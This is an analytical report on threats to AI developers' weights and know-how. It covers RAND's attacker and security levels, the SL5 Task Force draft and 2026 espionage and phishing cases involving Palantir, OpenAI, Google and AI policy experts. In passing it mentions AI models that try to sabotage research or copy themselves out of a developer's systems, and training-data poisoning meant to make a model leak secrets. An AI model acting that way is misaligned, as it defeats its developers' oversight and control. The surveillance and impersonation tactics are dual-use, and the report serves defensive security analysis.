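RAND used expert judgement to score each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each level of attacker. It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It collected first estimates, asked the experts to correct a draft, and then held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average, and it threw out opinions that known cases contradicted.

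A score is the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security, so it doesn't apply to a well-defended AI developer or to repeated attempts. If each operation had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeded would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). RAND believes the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though not all against AI companies.

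The score also accounts for any preparation the attack requires, but a reader can't tell how much preparation the experts had in mind. One expert may have scored extortion low because few gangs would dare to try it, and another because few gangs would find the right person to extort.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about weaker attackers. They disagreed widely about human intelligence, physical access, suppliers and eavesdropping, and about OC4 and OC5 attackers generally. So the estimates are least certain for the attacks that need the most reconnaissance and for the attackers with the most time to do it. RAND thinks its scores may be too low, because the experts don't know every method, and several with national security experience said most state operations they knew of had never become public.

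### The five security levels, and an example

RAND matched each attacker with a security level. SL1 is the protection that would probably stop an OC1 attacker, SL2 an OC2 attacker, and so on up to SL5.

SL1 and SL2 are mainly good ordinary practice, and they don't cover insiders. At SL3 the company must assume that the attacker may be an employee, may know of secret software flaws, or may have spent more time researching the system than its developers did. It therefore reduces the number of people who can access the weights and puts two independent layers of security around them. SL4 has four layers and SL5 has eight, so the attacker has more to learn about. In 2024 RAND thought that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take government help.

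The table compares what an OC3 gang and an OC5 operation might find out about an invented developer with 1,000 employees, one main office and a rented data centre. The middle columns are inferences from RAND's definitions, while the measures on the right come from RAND's security levels.

| Question | OC3 gang, several months | OC5 operation, several years | Measures that would limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
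| Who can reach the weights? | Guesses from job titles and research papers | A nearly complete list, with debts, relatives and travel | Fewer people with access (SL3), personal protection for those who have it (SL5) |
| How do the buildings work? | What a visitor or passer-by would see | Routines observed over months, overheard conversations | Logged visitors (SL2), sweeps for hidden devices (SL3), a ban on unauthorised devices (SL4) |
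| Which suppliers have a way in? | Those that appear in press releases and job advertisements | The suppliers' own files, after a break-in there | Reviews of suppliers (SL2), suppliers as secure as the developer (SL3) |
| How does the security work? | Names of some products | Design documents, or the memory of a former engineer | Decoy systems (SL3), secrecy about how the company protects the weights (SL4) |

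A disgruntled researcher, who is also OC3, could answer many of these questions from memory.

Hardly any of the measures would stop the gang's research, because the gang does it on websites that the developer doesn't control. Instead, the measures make what the gang learns less useful. For example, knowing a researcher's name doesn't help the gang much if he can use the weights only through software that prevents copying.

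But cutting access also lets attackers focus more effort on each person who still has it. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If our developer cut access to 20 people, far fewer could make a mistake or take a bribe, but an OC5 operation could assign 50 people to each of the 20. The personal protection that RAND recommends at SL5 makes more sense when each person could face that much attention.

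### Know-how that fits in a conversation

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, applied the same five levels of attacker to the theft of knowledge about how a developer trained its model. A thief may only need to hear a few sentences to learn this, while stealing the weights requires moving a very large file.

By one estimate, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods were 16 months out of date would need four times as much computing for the same result. Stolen methods could close that gap and would remain useful for later models, whereas stolen weights are one finished model. But the thief needs enough computers and skilled engineers to use the methods, and weights are useful to many more people.

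The 2026 list has 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Six of them are new:

- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside them
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- former employees
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later gives away secrets

All but the last involve watching people or talking to them. RAND also merged or dropped some of the older vectors and added others. As a result, the four categories that depend most on reconnaissance grew from 18 vectors to 29, and the four that cover ordinary hacking shrank from 15 to 10. These counts show where RAND focused its attention, but they don't measure risk.

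The 20 experts RAND consulted this time consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. They also saw a major risk in employees saying too much at a party or conference, which technical controls alone can't prevent. Some of the most valuable ideas are among the easiest to pass on. The experts thought an overheard phone call could have leaked the central idea of the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. They also considered former employees a feasible route for every attacker, including an OC1 amateur.

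An attacker seeking know-how therefore needs to find out who understands what, and who likes to talk about it. It is harder for a developer to keep track of everyone who has picked up an idea in conversation than to keep a list of the people with access to the weights.

The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that few people know a whole method. An attacker would then have to identify several people instead of one and work out how their pieces fit together. The report has its own five insight security levels. The top two would probably require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Under these restrictions, some researchers who are used to discussing their work with friends at rival companies might leave, which would add to the number of former employees.

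### What the SL5 Task Force adds

Both RAND reports are about keeping secrets. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, uses a wider threat model. It wants leading AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its contributors include security chiefs and engineers from those companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first draft of the standard in March 2026.

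The draft's main adversary is RAND's OC5, attacking a hypothetical developer that has almost automated its own research. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Rival states would then want to steal the model or stop the company from having it, so the draft covers sabotage as well as theft. It also covers protecting research, software, and the models' input and output data.

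An attacker planning sabotage needs different information from one planning theft. A thief looks for where the weights are stored, while a saboteur might look for a cooling system, a source of training data or a part that takes a year to replace. Under the draft, developers would screen all outside data for hidden attacks, but Thiergart and colleagues admit that existing methods don't work well enough against sophisticated adversaries.

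The threat model also includes, as a special kind of insider, AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the developer's systems. The first draft has no measures specifically for them, because most defences against states would also help against these models.

Many of the requirements, such as shielded buildings and special hardware, take years to put in place, which gives a patient attacker time to study the builders and suppliers. The task force also doubts whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. A company can interview an applicant's referees, but a foreign intelligence service may have read the applicant's old security clearance form.

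### Attackers who are already inside

Research on compressing stolen weights, including a 2026 paper, leaves out preparation. It assumes that the thief has already reached the file and examines how quickly he could get it out. That speed matters because RAND's SL4 and the task force's draft both rely partly on hardware that limits how much data can leave.

If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to two gigabytes a day, stealing them would take 1,000 days. If the thief can compress them to a tenth of their size, the theft would take only 100 days, giving the defenders less time to notice.

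This is useful for setting the limit, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to reach the file or how long they would have to study the company first. The limit also doesn't protect know-how, which someone can memorize and take out of the company.

### The public record on weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by experts from many countries, found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a leading developer's weights as of December 2025. None seems to have emerged between then and early October 2026.

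However, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had already given LLaMA to outside researchers, so nobody had to break into Meta to get it.

The lack of a publicly known theft of a leading model is fairly good evidence about criminals who would publicize a theft, but very weak evidence about states that would keep it quiet. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice, and a victim that does notice may not tell anyone. To use invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a leading model, and a 10% chance that such a theft would be public by now. The lack of a public case should lower her estimate only to about 28%. If she instead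 starts with a 30% chance that a criminal gang has stolen one, she might put the chance of publicity at 80%, because she expects the gang to demand a ransom or sell the model. Her estimate should then fall to about 8%.

The lack of known thefts by leading states is also weak evidence that the defences work. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. If that outside estimate is right, then by RAND's definitions these companies could stop most gangs but shouldn't expect to stop an ordinary operation by a leading state. In that case, something other than good security would have to explain why no such theft is known. States may not have tried very hard, or may have succeeded undetected.

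They may instead have gone after know-how. The same article mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. Although such a system is unlikely to hold model weights, it is a good place to find researchers discussing how they train their models.

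## Surveillance of Palantir staff and a listening device at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, federal prosecutors in San Francisco brought two cases involving the kind of surveillance and eavesdropping that worried RAND's experts. They accuse a Russian man of following a software company's employees and collecting their home addresses, and they accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder behind a television. Both men have pleaded not guilty, and neither has stood trial.

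### The case against Igor D'iu

The Justice Department announced the indictment of Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, on 18 November 2026. The charges are conspiring to act as an agent of a foreign government, acting as one without notifying the attorney general, interstate stalking, and fraud with identity documents. Together they carry up to 21 years in prison, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'Unacceptable attempt at intimidation'*. D'iu denied all the charges in court on 24 November. He remains in custody, and his next hearing is on 17 December, according to Life.ru's *Россиянин Дью отверг все предъявленные ему обвинения в американском суде*.

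The court papers don't name the company whose staff he allegedly watched. According to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*, Bloomberg first identified it as Palantir, and a person familiar with the investigation told Reuters the same. Palantir is a software and defence company that doesn't develop frontier models (the most advanced AI models), and the alleged motive was Ukraine's use of its software in the war with Russia. The case is therefore weak evidence about Russia's interest in AI developers. But it shows in unusual detail how someone might study a technology company's staff in person, and the same methods could be used on employees of AI developers, who also take their laptops to cafés.

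Most of the detail comes from an FBI agent's sworn statement to the court. The dates below follow Defence24's *Palantir targeted by Russian intelligence*, an analysis of that statement, with a few additions from other press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What the FBI and prosecutors allege |
|---|---|
| 7 June | D'iu flies from Istanbul to Mexico City |
| 31 July | His phone first appears in the United States, near McAllen, Texas |
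| August | He searches online for employees' home addresses |
| 19 August to 4 September | His phone spends long periods near the company's office in Palo Alto |
| 2 September | He follows an employee who is leaving work |
| 3 September | He follows another employee for almost 30 miles |
| 4 September | Palo Alto police phone him |
| After 4 September | He changes his car and phone number, goes to Nevada and comes back |
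| 8 October | FBI agents search his home |
| 30 October | The FBI arrests him |

D'iu told the FBI that someone had recruited him over the messaging app Telegram to gather information in the United States. One of his contacts gave him his plane ticket, and another person helped him cross the border from Mexico. When he asked his handlers who he was working for, they answered "the Motherland", according to Hindustan Times' *Russian man accused of spying targeted workers of Palantir*.

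His handlers allegedly sent him to a café near the office to work out which customers were employees and photograph their screens. They also told him to take his own laptop to particular places near the company, so they could connect to it from abroad and try to collect data from people nearby. D'iu said he had to stay a few minutes at first and later up to three hours. The FBI doesn't state in the published documents whether the handlers obtained any data this way.

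The alleged surveillance then moved from the office to employees' homes. One of the addresses D'iu looked up belonged to a senior executive. According to CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*, FBI agents also found messages with photographs and addresses of at least four employees. His handlers wanted him to pose as a food delivery driver to check that the employees lived at those addresses.

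The woman D'iu followed on 3 September noticed him. She took back roads and turned into a supermarket car park, but he stayed behind her and ran a red light to keep up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (2026). She called 911, and he drove off once she reached the San Francisco police. She had part of his registration number, which Palo Alto police used to trace the rental car and then D'iu. He told them he had wanted to ask her on a date.

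In October, agents found a notebook with ten handwritten addresses. Reuters reported that at least five were linked to employees' homes, while the Los Angeles Times and CBS News reported that all ten belonged to employees. The agents also found profiles of at least three employees, listing their education, past jobs, strengths and weaknesses, and relatives' names.

The company couldn't have seen him look up addresses, and it isn't clear that anyone in the café noticed him taking photographs. He attracted attention by chasing a frightened woman through traffic. A more careful person could have gathered the same information without encountering the police.

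### What the surveillance was for

Most of the alleged instructions make sense only if the employees don't notice anything. Dressing as a delivery driver, for example, wouldn't frighten anyone, and D'iu's handlers told him to leave town once the police had phoned him. Officials have nevertheless mostly described the operation as intimidation. The US attorney in San Francisco, Craig Missakian, called it an operation "to target and harass employees", and a senior Justice Department official said that such conduct, if proven, was an attempt at intimidation. The woman in the car did have reason to be afraid. D'iu's behaviour on 3 September fits intimidation better than the instructions do, since he kept following her after she had obviously seen him, but he may have been trying to go unnoticed and failed.

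The photographs of screens and the instructions about the laptop are more direct evidence that the handlers wanted access to the company's data. Inshe.tv's *У США арештували громадянина РФ, який шпигував за співробітниками Palantir* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the case told NBC News that D'iu seemed to want access to Palantir's internal systems, and that an industry source told the BBC it was surprising that Russia had risked sending someone to get in "physically". Both said that nobody had breached the company's systems. These sources are anonymous, and at least one of Reuters' sources was close to Palantir, which has an interest in stressing that its defences held.

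The most worrying possibility is that the profiles were preparation for violence. Someone planning to hurt an employee would want a photograph and a confirmed home address. But prosecutors haven't charged D'iu with planning violence, and the press accounts of the search mention no weapon. The profiles also contain a lot that an attacker wouldn't need, such as employees' education and weaknesses, which are more useful for recruiting, blackmailing or deceiving them.

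The documents best fit an intelligence-gathering operation, with the company's data as one aim and its employees as possible means of access to the company. They don't show what the handlers meant to do with the addresses. The handlers may not have decided, because the same notebook could be used to recruit employees, burgle their homes or kill them. D'iu might not have known their plans, if they wouldn't even tell him who they were.

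His operation is also hard to place on RAND's scale. One man with rented transport, no obvious training and about $18,000 in cash looks like an OC2 attacker. But Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026) cites an Associated Press report that the FBI believes the plot fits a Russian intelligence service's habit of working through proxies. If so, a very capable state chose a cheap operation. D'iu had about ten weeks between his first known day in the country and the search of his home, but his sponsors could keep what he sent them and replace him.

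### The recorder behind the television

OpenAI's security staff found the recorder on 30 September 2026. It was the size of a thumb, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television in a conference room where executives held meetings and briefed government officials. OpenAI described the device as sophisticated. The basic model costs $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), but its maker had encrypted the contents.

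OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to trace the device to an employee. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, on 9 October. He had studied at MIT, worked at Meta for five years, become a permanent US resident in 2020 and joined OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI fired him and said it had seen no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

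The complaint against Alfozan, reported in The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI*, describes a good deal of preparation. Before he allegedly planted the device on 28 September, he asked a productivity tool about meeting rooms, their capacity and calendars, where senior leaders sat, and when outside partners were visiting. From 24 September, someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask about building, testing and hiding a recorder. Cameras filmed Alfozan several times near the conference room, which he was not authorized to use. After finding the device, OpenAI installed the first camera inside the room. On 5 October that camera recorded him apparently looking behind the television, and at about the same time security staff found a similar recorder in his bag.

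His questions about rooms and calendars were discovery, since he was asking from inside the company. He put them to OpenAI's own Codex, according to the Financial Times, as relayed by Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. An AI system that can search a company's internal information saves an insider much of the work of walking around, chatting to assistants and looking at several calendars. It also gives investigators a written list of what he wanted to know, which they wouldn't have had if he had asked colleagues in person.

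### What the court record shows

On 27 October a grand jury indicted Alfozan for intercepting oral communications, an offence with a maximum sentence of five years. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes that the indictment doesn't include theft of trade secrets or economic espionage, and Alfozan isn't charged with acting as a foreign agent. His first lawyer, William Pernik, emphasised this, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and asked people not to draw conclusions from his client's nationality.

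Most of the argument in court so far has been about whether Alfozan would flee. *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reports that he, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. The defence said that his parental leave was about to start and that his wife couldn't stay in the country beyond that date. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his entire bond. Judge Alex Tse compared the offer to a blank cheque and refused bail on 19 October.

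In mid-November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of nothing to show he had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for a foreign state, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But on 23 November they opposed bail, saying they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of meetings and conversations at OpenAI, and that many of these involved what "may be trade secrets". Someone had sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject and transcribed some of them with AI. His phone held a photograph of what looked like the confidential terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company. Bloomberg's account of the filing appears in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*.

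The prosecutors also said he had been in touch with officials of the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, and had repeatedly asked Codex about OpenAI's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, a Saudi AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. According to Metz and Mekelburg, prosecutors said a member of the royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project.

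The judge released Alfozan the next day on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said there were 540 recordings and that Alfozan's computer held trade-secret material. Alfozan's new lawyer, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove illusory. The defence has described Alfozan's actions as those of an over-curious tinkerer. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence wants a delay.

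OpenAI found the device about two days after its alleged installation, but prosecutors say the recorded meetings and conversations took place throughout September. If they are right about both, he had been recording for weeks before anyone noticed, and the two-day period covers only the last device.

Even if a jury finds that he made the recordings, they don't show whom he made them for. He might have passed them to Saudi officials, kept them to help his own career in Saudi Arabia, or made them only out of curiosity. As a Saudi engineer who organised events for Saudi visitors, he had innocent reasons to know the minister and ask about the visit. Those reasons don't explain a hidden recorder, but the contacts could have been innocent even if he hid one.

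An earlier case at Twitter involved stronger evidence of spying for a state. In 2019 prosecutors charged two former employees and a go-between with acting as illegal Saudi agents, and alleged that the Saudi government had rewarded them with hundreds of thousands of dollars and a luxury watch, according to Fox59's *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2019). The employees had looked up personal information about critics of the Saudi government. Press accounts of the filings against Alfozan mention contacts but no payments.

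### When the collecting is the theft

In January 2026 prosecutors won a conviction against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets. Google hired him in 2019, and while he worked there he took more than 500 confidential files, according to the US Department of Justice, and secretly worked for two companies in China. One paid him $14,800 a month, according to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024). Another employee scanned Ding's badge at the California office to make it look as though he was there when he was in China.

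The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer, and a network card that connects them. Ding wanted the files themselves, so copying them was the theft rather than preparation for a later attack. D'iu's notebook, by contrast, was of little use until someone acted on it. A defender who finds a notebook of addresses can still warn the people in it, but Ding had already taken the files by the time Google's investigators interviewed him in December 2023.

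Alfozan's alleged recordings could belong to either type, since an eavesdropper records both and can sort them afterwards. Conversations about how to train a model contain algorithmic insights that would be immediately valuable to a rival, while conversations about who is leaving or who disagrees with whom would be more useful to someone planning an approach.

It's also uncertain how closely the Chinese state was involved with Ding. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, wrote that he gave the material to China. In the original charges, prosecutors said he was trying to enrich himself and two companies. They later alleged that he had prepared an application to a Chinese government talent programme and shown his employees slides about China's national AI policy. The later allegations suggest that he hoped for the state's support, but not that he took its orders.

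### What developers have done

OpenAI was warning its staff about spies before it found the recorder. In one training scenario, a parent who is secretly a spy keeps turning up with a child at a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee and asks about work. Trainers also tell a story about an American diplomat in Russia who turned away a blonde woman with champagne at his hotel room, then a redhead, and then a young man. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings.

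OpenAI also tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to put privacy filters on their screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards after use in case a cleaner is working for a spy. The first two rules would have helped against the methods in the D'iu case. D'iu allegedly had to work out which café customers were employees and took some of his photographs from an angle, where a filter would have darkened the screen.

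Developers have also changed their buildings and hired people from intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put up turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separated its public meeting rooms from its private ones. An FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security. Meta keeps its superintelligence researchers in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching for threats among its own employees. In a filing before its stock market listing, it warned investors about applicants with false identities and about states or competitors pressuring people after they join.

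These measures work best against strangers in the building and carelessness outside it, and less well against an employee who already has a badge. Only executives and their assistants could book the conference room at OpenAI, but that rule didn't physically keep anyone else out, and the room had no camera. A routine sweep of the room, of the kind RAND recommends from SL3 upwards, found the device. None of these measures would have kept anyone's home address out of D'iu's notebook.

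### Guesses about how many spies there are

Randy Watt, whose firm carries out security assessments for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, is 90% certain that spies have already got into the big AI companies. Both figures are opinions, and neither report gives a method behind them. Watt's firm also sells its services to companies that worry about spies.

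Coxon's figure is less alarming than it sounds, because someone can be almost sure that there are spies and still think there are very few. Suppose the leading companies have 10,000 employees between them, and each employee has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a spy. The companies would have two spies on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 86%. Coxon's figure doesn't help in deciding how much to restrict the employees who aren't spies.

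### What it costs to be careful

A privacy filter costs a few dollars and doesn't interfere with anyone's work. Closed buildings and separated projects are more disruptive, because researchers learn from colleagues on other projects. RAND's experts had warned that some researchers would leave if a company restricted their conversations too much.

A monitoring system that looks for employees who read documents outside their own project and then talk to outsiders might catch a spy, but it would also catch someone collecting evidence of a safety problem to take to a regulator or journalist. Several warnings about AI developers have come from their own current or former staff, so companies that expand this kind of monitoring should also give employees a protected way to report concerns without the security team seeing their reports.

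Suspicion of foreign staff is the most divisive issue here. Officials in the Trump administration have called AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a security vulnerability, and allege that some of them share secrets with Beijing. The argument has some basis, because a government can put pressure on citizens whose families still live under its control, and may find it easier to appeal to their loyalty. Ding is a Chinese national, and Alfozan is a Saudi national.

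But nationality is a poor way to identify individual spies, even if it raises the risk. Suppose a company had 3,000 American employees, one of them a spy, and 2,000 foreign employees, three of them spies. A foreign employee would be 4.5 times as likely to be a spy as an American one. Yet if the company treated every foreign employee as a suspect, it would be wrong about 1,997 of them and would miss the American spy. Ahmad Abouammo, one of the two Twitter employees, was an American citizen. A court sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

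The policy would also hurt the companies. Much of the world's best AI talent comes from China, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals. A researcher who leaves because colleagues treat her as a suspect legally takes years of know-how with her, possibly to the country the company was worried about. Know-how also moves between American companies. xAI has sued an engineer who went to OpenAI, alleging that he took confidential files with him.

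Investigators didn't need a nationality rule to find a suspect in any of these cases. A woman noticed a car behind her, a security team checked the back of a television, and Google discovered what Ding was doing and called him in for an interview. Rules about behaviour can apply to everybody, such as a requirement to declare outside jobs or to explain a request for an executive's calendar. Ding was working for two other companies while Google employed him, which would have been worth knowing regardless of his nationality.

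## False identities used to approach AI experts and developers

Igor D'iu allegedly spent weeks in cafés and rental cars to learn about one company's employees. An attacker can learn about the AI industry with less effort by sending emails under the name of someone the recipient would be glad to hear from. In 2026 a group of hackers tried this on people who study AI policy at American think tanks, universities and law firms. The main source is *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), a report by Proofpoint, an American company that sells email security. Proofpoint calls the group TA419 and describes it as "China-aligned", but does not say that the Chinese government employs it.

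### An invitation, a reply, a link

The group's first known approach to an AI policy expert came in February 2026, when an analyst at a US think tank received an email that seemed to come from a senior Anthropic employee. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* explains that the US military's use of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, was a matter of public debate.

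On 8 July the hackers began impersonating Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Later they impersonated Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. Their emails invited people to join a fictitious "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate Foreign Relations Committee report on AI export controls and supply chains.

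These first emails contained no malicious links, so an email filter had little to detect. If the target replied, the hackers sent a link that supposedly led to more information but opened a fake login page, which they could use to take over the target's online account.

A reply was useful to the attackers even if the target never clicked the link. It confirmed that the address worked and that the target believed the false name and was interested in the topic. The invitation therefore served as reconnaissance, even though it was part of the same exchange as the malicious link.

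Some impostors ask questions without sending a link. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, has warned about people who have posed as senior American officials since at least 2023 and who sometimes ask only about US policy. An expert who thinks a former White House official wants her opinion may write a long and candid answer.

Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This is a minimum, because a security company sees only part of the world's email. RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* also reports that the full scale may be larger, and that analysts have found no confirmed break-in or leak. Nobody has said publicly whether any of the targets lost control of an account.

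Reuters independently identified one target, Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy. Engler had received an invitation from "Parker" to join an AI policy project. He said it "felt slightly, nebulously off", so he asked other people in the field and realised that he was dealing with an impostor. The real Parker told Reuters that Engler was one of two people who received suspicious messages in her name in early July.

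Proofpoint advises people to check an unexpected approach through another channel, as Engler did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*. This works because an impostor who controls an email address usually doesn't control the real person's phone. Proofpoint also recommends passkeys, a login method that works only on the genuine website. A small policy institute probably can't run training sessions about spies for its staff, as OpenAI can.

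### What the hackers had to know

El Cronista's *La política de IA de EEUU, en la mira* points out that the emails relied on real names, institutions and debates related to the targets' work. For the February email, the hackers needed an analyst who might have views on military AI, an Anthropic employee senior enough to ask for those views, and a current dispute that made the request seem natural. For the July emails, they had to know who worked on AI regulation or export controls and whose invitation those people would take seriously.

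They could have found most of this on staff pages, in published articles and in the news. Policy experts can't do much about that, since they want officials and journalists to find them.

The hackers also had to judge how well the recipient knew the person they were imitating. Recipients might ignore an invitation from a stranger, but they would notice the wrong tone in a close friend's email or call the friend about it. Parker and Engler had both worked at the White House, so an email from her was believable. Engler's unease suggests that the hackers knew more about Parker's career than about her writing style, though he didn't say what had bothered him.

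An earlier case seems to have required less public information. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign Impersonates US Congressman* reports that in 2025 a House of Representatives committee on competition with China said hackers had approached four committee staff while posing as a representative of ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned manufacturer. All four were working on a confidential investigation into ZPMC. Someone had evidently worked out who was on the investigation, or had heard it from the company, which may have known who was investigating it.

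TA419 may have had private information too. It has targeted think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*. If any of those attempts worked, the stolen emails would show who consults whom and how they address each other, which would help the group write more convincing false emails. There is no public evidence that this happened.

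An AI policy expert's inbox may contain messages from developers, such as a draft response to a proposed law or a question about export rules. Anthropic's security team can't protect those messages once they are in the expert's account.

People who work on export controls rarely know how to train a model. Proofpoint thinks the choice of targets suggests "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". Its analyst Mark Kelly called the targeting of AI experts an extension of TA419's usual interests, which include defence, energy and foreign policy. This reading is sensible because American export controls affect which chips Chinese companies can buy, so early knowledge of a change would be valuable to Beijing even if the hackers never reached a developer's network. The campaign is good evidence that somebody wants to know about AI policy, but it reveals little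 about threats to model weights.

### How far to trust the attribution

Proofpoint gave three grounds for linking TA419 to China: the group's malware, the internet infrastructure behind its attacks, and targets that match the priorities of Chinese intelligence. The malware and infrastructure are better evidence than the targets, because hackers often reuse tools and servers, as the group that attacked Lockheed Martin did in 2009. But they aren't conclusive, since TA419 built its fake login page from a free kit that anyone can download, although the code it added is more distinctive.

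The choice of targets is weaker evidence that the hackers are Chinese, because Russia, American allies and investors would like to know what the US government plans to do about AI too. It's also circular to identify the hackers by their targets and then use that identification to explain the targets.

The Chinese embassy in Washington didn't immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage. In a similar case in 2025, the embassy said that China opposes hacking and "firmly opposes smearing others without solid evidence" (Mack, 2025, *Chinese Hackers Impersonated GOP Rep. Moolenaar*). A government would say this whether or not it was responsible, so the denial is very weak evidence.

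In that case, hackers had posed as John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee, and asked trade groups, law firms and government agencies for comments on draft sanctions. Proofpoint blamed a China-aligned group that it calls TA415, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Wall Street Journal's sources named APT41, which is roughly the same group under another company's name. In its own published account, the committee blamed actors affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party and said their use of cloud services to hide their activity was a hallmark of state hackers. Ordinary criminals also hide behind cloud services, and the committee isn't neutral, since its chairman was the person impersonated and is a prominent critic of China. Still, it had the emails and did its own technical analysis, so the evidence for the tactic doesn't come from one company alone.

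Almost everything reported about TA419 comes from Proofpoint's research. Help Net Security, ITPro, Infosecurity Magazine, El Cronista and RBC-Ukraine all retell that research, so their five articles amount to one source. Only Reuters added witnesses, Engler and Parker, who can confirm that somebody sent the emails but not who it was.

Security companies are often the first to see an attack because they filter their customers' mail. They can also compare one customer's suspicious email with thousands of others, which a think tank can't do. But Proofpoint sells protection against false emails and stolen accounts, so its reports on these attacks also advertise its products. Still, it would lose customers if it made anything up, and its advice to check invitations by phone costs nothing to follow. The commercial pressure is more likely to affect what a company chooses to publish, since a report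 on a Chinese spy using an Anthropic name in an email attracts more attention than one on a criminal sending a fake invoice.

A security company's account is therefore most credible on what it saw, less credible on who did it, and least credible on why they did it or how common it is. This also applies to CrowdStrike, another company that sells security, when it makes claims about groups targeting AI companies. An increase in the number of groups it reports could mean that more hackers are interested in AI, that CrowdStrike is monitoring more AI customers' networks, or that it has given new names to hackers it already knew about.

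### SweetSpecter's attempt on OpenAI

Two years before the TA419 report, Proofpoint found a phishing campaign that did target a developer's employees. In May 2024, fewer than ten people connected with the same "leading U.S.-based artificial intelligence organization" received an AI-themed email sent from a free account and meant to install malware, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). Proofpoint calls the group behind the campaign UNK_SweetSpecter, and ITPro reports that its targets included OpenAI employees and people in universities and government.

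In an October 2024 report on misuse of its models, OpenAI said its existing security controls had kept the emails from reaching employees' work inboxes. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but it could check its own mail systems, which makes it a more reliable source than Proofpoint on this point. A company can't filter its employees' private email in the same way.

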